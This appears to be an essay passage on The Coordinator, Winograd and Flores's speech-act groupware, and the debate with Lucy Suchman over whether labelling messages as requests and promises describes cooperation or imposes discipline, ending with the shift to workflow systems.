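| Alex makes the request | Robin, 15 September | 1 October | None |
| Robin makes a counter-offer | Alex, 25 September | 1 October | 10 October |
| Alex accepts | None | 10 October | 10 October |
| Robin reports completion | Alex, 11 October | 10 October | 10 October, in Alex's records only |
| Alex declares completion | None | None | None |

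A conversation was complete when no dates were left. After Robin's report, Robin's computer no longer listed the promise as outstanding, because Robin had declared it fulfilled, but Alex's computer kept it until Alex agreed. The program stored what each person had declared, so it did not have to decide whether the budget was ready.

Because each computer kept its own record of the conversation, the two records could differ. For example, Robin might send a promise just as Alex cancelled the request. When a computer received a move that was not allowed according to its own record, it filed the message as a free-form comment, and Alex and Robin had to sort out the confusion themselves.

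The program in the patent also ends conversations differently from the published diagram. In the diagram, declining or cancelling completes the conversation at once, but in the program the conversation stays open until the other party declares it complete. The inventors give the example of a man who cancels a trip to help a colleague on Thursday, after which the colleague withdraws the request. The man can't rebook the trip, so it seems wrong for the colleague's message to close the matter. Some of the program's ready-made text addresses the same problem with an apology, the sentence "Thank you for any work you have performed on it" and an invitation to ask for compensation. The designers had evidently found that they could not leave users to handle the consequences of backing out entirely by themselves.

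### Why the program did not read the messages

Winograd gives the one-word message "Noon?" as an example of a perfectly clear request. Two people who often have lunch together will understand it as an invitation, although it does not mention lunch or a place. To work this out from the text, a program would need the kind of background that Winograd and Flores doubted anyone could write down.

The Coordinator could offer the recipient the right replies without interpreting "Noon?", because the sender had already labelled the message as a request. If the recipient promised, the program could add the request to a list of commitments and remind both people of any date they had entered. People interpret the language, and the program handles what they have explicitly declared about its structure. Winograd calls this division a key design issue.

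The program therefore depended on users to label their messages honestly and carefully. A user could choose "Promise", delete the standard text and write "I'll try, but don't count on it." The recipient would see the doubt, but the program would still list the message as a promise.

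## Does the scheme describe how people work together, or impose a discipline on them?

In their account of conversations for action, Winograd and Flores make the descriptive claim that people in every culture coordinate their work by requesting, promising, declining and negotiating, whatever words they use. They also make the practical claim that people in offices work together better when software makes them state which of these acts they are performing.

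The Italian and Japanese examples support the descriptive claim at best, and they make the practical claim harder to defend. Programmers can replace the Italian word for "request" with the word for "invite". But if Japanese office workers decline by hints that their listeners recognise, translating a menu that includes "Decline" won't help, because choosing that option would still require the directness they avoid.

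Flores and colleagues recognise the difficulty. Requests and promises may be universal, they write, but "doing it and being explicit about it are two very different things." They imagine someone who wants a visitor to leave, so he looks at his watch and stacks up the things on his desk. Saying "I request that you leave" would have the same aim, but the visitor would take it quite differently.

Flores and colleagues recommend explicitness anyway because people in a large company often don't know one another well enough to tell what a remark means, as members of a small, close-knit group do. They also often communicate in writing, without a shrug or a tone of voice to go by. Managers can make strangers predictable by imposing rigid procedures, but then nobody can depart from the routine. The Coordinator is meant to show who has asked whom for what while leaving people free to decide how to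 respond. It would have helped the employee whose manager said "It would be nice to have those figures by Friday", because the manager would have had to decide whether that was a request.

They also expected the program to teach its users. A user who has to choose between "Offer" and "Request" must ask himself what he is trying to do, and they hoped he would keep asking when away from the computer. Critics called programs of this kind "missionary software". Flores and colleagues replied that people would probably reject, ignore or subvert a program that outsiders forced on them.

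### What happened in offices

The favourable reports come mainly from people with a stake in the program. In the book, Winograd and Flores write that teams on large software projects said it had greatly improved productivity. Flores and colleagues add that people who learn to notice requests and promises spend less time on talk that leads to no action, but they offer no measurements.

Their remarks about where the program worked poorly are easier to believe, since they had no reason to invent them. New users could find labelled requests unfriendly, and some complained of regimentation. The program worked best where people felt secure in their positions and knew which requests they could decline without fear.

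In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, cites a 1986 field experiment by Johnson and colleagues and a 1990 conference paper by Christine Bullen and John Bennett. According to Suchman, both found that users used some features of the program and ignored others as it suited them. She doesn't say how many people did this or which features they ignored.

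Suchman notes that one could blame the design or the users for that finding, but she prefers to credit the program's success to its adaptability and not to the theory behind it. The explanation may also be more ordinary. Researchers found that groupware, software for people working together, often had problems because of poor training, mistaken expectations or too few users. *Groupware and Social Dynamics* attributes many expensive failures to developers who misunderstood what such software requires of people. Someone who never chose "Counter-offer" may have objected to the theory, or may never have learned what the command was for. The studies suggest that people could use the program without accepting its whole discipline, but they don't settle whether those who did accept it worked together any better.

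### Suchman's objection

Suchman doubts that people have a fully formed intention that can be labelled before they speak. Researchers who analyse recorded conversations have found that speakers change what they are saying as their listeners react. Suppose Ruth, who needed the financial report, begins by asking Daniel whether he is busy this afternoon. If he groans, she can leave it as a friendly question, and if he says no, she can go on to ask for the figures. She might not have known beforehand which speech act she was about to perform. Suchman cites John Bowers and John Churcher, who warn that designers who ignore this indeterminacy risk "unwittingly coercing their users".

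This objection is stronger for speech than for written messages. Ruth finishes a message before Daniel sees any of it, so he cannot change it by groaning partway through. But she may still want to leave its purpose open until he answers, and the program makes that difficult.

Suchman's larger concern is power. She borrows an example from the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who asked why American teenagers invented elaborate classifications of cars and their drivers when adults already had words for them. Adults applied the category "teenager" to the young, but the young themselves decided who counted as a "hotrodder" and how one should behave. Office workers also have their own subtle ways of describing and judging what their colleagues say, and Suchman asks what was wrong with those ways.

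Suchman takes from the philosopher Michel Foucault the idea of discipline as detailed training of behaviour, such as the drilling of eighteenth-century soldiers. She thinks The Coordinator trains people to declare their intentions in an approved form, and leaves a record that colleagues can use to hold one another to account. She also points out that Flores and colleagues promise to relieve a "panicked, confused atmosphere" but say that the program works best where authority is already settled. She concludes that the program helps reproduce an established social order.

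The record can also protect people from the person in charge. If Ruth complains that the report omits the overseas branch, Daniel can show that she accepted his counter-offer. The program would also inconvenience a manager who drops hints and later denies having asked for anything.

Still, people with little power have more to lose, and "Decline" is not much use to someone who would be punished for choosing it. Flores and colleagues say that in an unstable organisation it can be very useful to suggest an action without requesting it, just to see how people respond. They also admit that users cannot fully escape the labels by sending a free-form message, because the recipient knows that the sender could have chosen "Request" and did not. *Groupware Environments as Action Constitutive Resources* makes the related complaint that Winograd's theory leaves out the organisation around the conversations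 and the ways his protocols constrain people.

### Winograd's grandfather and the ledger

In *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination* (1994), Winograd replied that Suchman had mistaken a tool for a complete theory of behaviour. He and Flores wanted to know how to help people act, and he agreed that no systematic account could capture all of social life. The choreographer Rudolf Laban's systematic notation for dance did not stop people from studying dances in other ways. Winograd said that computer scientists make up typologies because the only programs they know how to build need fixed categories.

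Suchman had compared the program's records to a bookkeeper's ledger. Winograd accepted the comparison and gave the example of his grandfather, who started a small business early in the twentieth century. His grandfather put money in his pocket when he sold something and took it out when he bought something. This worked with an employee or two, but as the business grew, he had to keep track of what the money was for, and the tax authorities wanted more than his recollection of the year's transactions. A company with 10,000 employees around the world could not manage its money this way. Winograd argued that if each business invented its own accounting, no two could settle their accounts with each other. He thought that large organisations need a shared structure for commitments for the same reason.

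The comparison with bookkeeping works well for deadlines and for lists of who owes whom an answer. It works less well for the speech acts themselves, because labelling a hint as a request makes it a different kind of act, whereas recording a payment in a ledger doesn't change the sum.

Winograd also claims less for the theory in his reply than he and his co-authors did in the 1988 article. In the article, they said that they were laying bare how action and cooperation are constituted. In the reply, he says that a theory is valid if the structure built on it proves useful, and that other theories of the same activity may be valid too. He has not given up the older claim, since he still says that requests, commitments and declarations of completion are implicit whenever people coordinate their actions. But he does not need that claim to defend the software, which can be useful even to people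 who reject the claim, just as a ledger is useful to people who don't believe that trade consists of debits and credits.

Winograd conceded several of Suchman's practical points. He agreed that explicit commitments suit some organisations better than others, that workers must help designers represent their work, and that it is dangerous to think any representation captures everything that matters to those workers.

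### Who chooses the categories?

The journal Computer Supported Cooperative Work then published twelve commentaries on the dispute in 1995, along with Suchman's response, *Speech Acts and Voices*. According to Suchman, Michael Lynch mainly disputed the claim that the program reveals a structure already present in people's actions, which he separated from the claim that it supplies a standard to hold people to. Suchman was more concerned with the second claim, and said she would object to any universal scheme of categories for regulating behaviour in organisations, whether or not it came from speech-act theory.

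R. H. R. Harper complained that Suchman had missed the chance to study people using The Coordinator. She agreed that nobody can understand a technology without such studies, but defended her decision to examine what its designers wrote. Their writing is a reasonable basis for criticizing their aims but a weaker one for saying how the program affected its users, as Suchman partly acknowledged when she called the link between a design and its use indeterminate. She also accepted Wanda Orlikowski's point that categories can enable people as well as constrain them, and that only a study of particular users can show which is happening.

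D. W. Randall asked whether the categories themselves do any harm. Suchman's first paper had quoted a colleague who compared the control of names in organisations to missionaries banning native names. Randall asked whether it was the new names or the ban that cut later generations off from their past, and Suchman answered, "Both." She also admitted that she was deeply undecided about how far a thing's design determines how people use it. If only the ban does harm, a company could avoid it by making The Coordinator optional. But if the categories also do harm, even people who volunteered to use the program might find colleagues judging them by how many promises they kept.

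Bill Curtis expected organisations to judge such systems by performance, not politics. Suchman replied that somebody has to decide what counts as good performance, and that people in the same organisation often want different things. A manager may count it a success when staff answer every request within a day, while the staff may find they now have less time to do what they promised. Suchman said that Winograd speaks in a managerial voice and presents it as neutral, though she added that a managerial point of view is not oppressive in itself.

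This version of her argument is stronger than the one about soldiers, because she doesn't have to show that the program resembles military drill. The comparison with bookkeeping doesn't refute it either, since accounts can be useful to a business and still follow rules that others set for their own purposes. In Winograd's own story, one reason for keeping accounts was that the tax authorities demanded them.

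Winograd and Suchman ended up disagreeing more about principles than about practice. Both wanted the people who do the work to have a say in how software represents it, but Suchman called the basic premises of the language/action perspective, the design approach that grew out of the book, incompatible with her own values. She still called Winograd a role model for thoughtful design, and the two had worked together for years in Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility.

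### Paying attention to talk

O'Malley objects in *Book Reviews* that The Coordinator conflicts with the book's own philosophy. Winograd and Flores take from Heidegger the idea that a person hammering a nail does not think about the hammer. They say much the same about conversation, whose structure people notice only in a breakdown. Yet the program makes users attend to that structure when nothing has gone wrong. O'Malley adds that Winograd and Flores admit the method does not suit every kind of conversation, but never justify using it for the kinds they chose.

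Flores and colleagues concede the fact on which her objection rests. They write that the label is part of a message's meaning, and that merely having to ask oneself "Am I making a request here?" changes the situation. But they think the labels will stop sounding stiff to a group that uses the program for long enough. They point out that people got used to ordinary electronic mail, which also forces a choice on them because they must name their recipients, while in conversation they can make a remark without deciding whom it is for.

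One could develop their answer by comparing a new user to a learner driver, who at first thinks about every gear change and later stops noticing them. If choosing "Request" became equally automatic, the program would no longer conflict with the philosophy. But users would also learn little from it, because they learn by stopping to ask what they are doing. O'Malley's objection therefore weakens the hope that the program would educate people about their commitments. It matters less for the lists and reminders, which are useful even to someone who labels messages without thinking, as long as the labels are right.

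### From messages to workflows

The scheme lasted longest in work that already had a fixed form. In *Email Reimagined*, Bogue recalls that Action Technologies later sold The Coordinator to DaVinci, a competing mail vendor. By then the ideas had moved into workflow systems, which pass documents and tasks from one person to the next. Action Technologies' ActionWorkflow treated a business process as a set of linked conversations. Ljungberg and Holm trace the spread of speech-act theory from The Coordinator into industrial workflow management, and note that criticism of the theory grew as more people used it.

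Winograd reports much greater success with engineering change orders in a large manufacturing division than with researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. Other successful applications ran on Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents and messages, and handled routines such as the paperwork and meetings involved in hiring. His rule of thumb is that people are more likely to resent explicit structure if they have been managing with ordinary email, and to welcome it if they have been struggling with paper forms and inflexible software. He is again reporting on his own products, but his account includes a failure and fits what Kaasbøll saw on the hospital ward, where a form already served as the doctor's request for a medicine.

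The move to workflows partly answers O'Malley. When a manager sends a hiring form for approval, the form already counts as a request, so nobody has to stop and label it. But the move makes Suchman's question more pressing. Users of The Coordinator at least chose the label for each message, whereas the designer of a workflow decides in advance who may ask, who must answer and which answers are possible.

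Winograd's answer was to involve the staff. Action Technologies sold a tool for drawing workflows as diagrams that people with little knowledge of computers could follow, and the company's methods called for staff to help describe and put together their own processes. Winograd granted that this might not be participatory design in every sense, and he did not say whether staff could refuse a step that their managers wanted.
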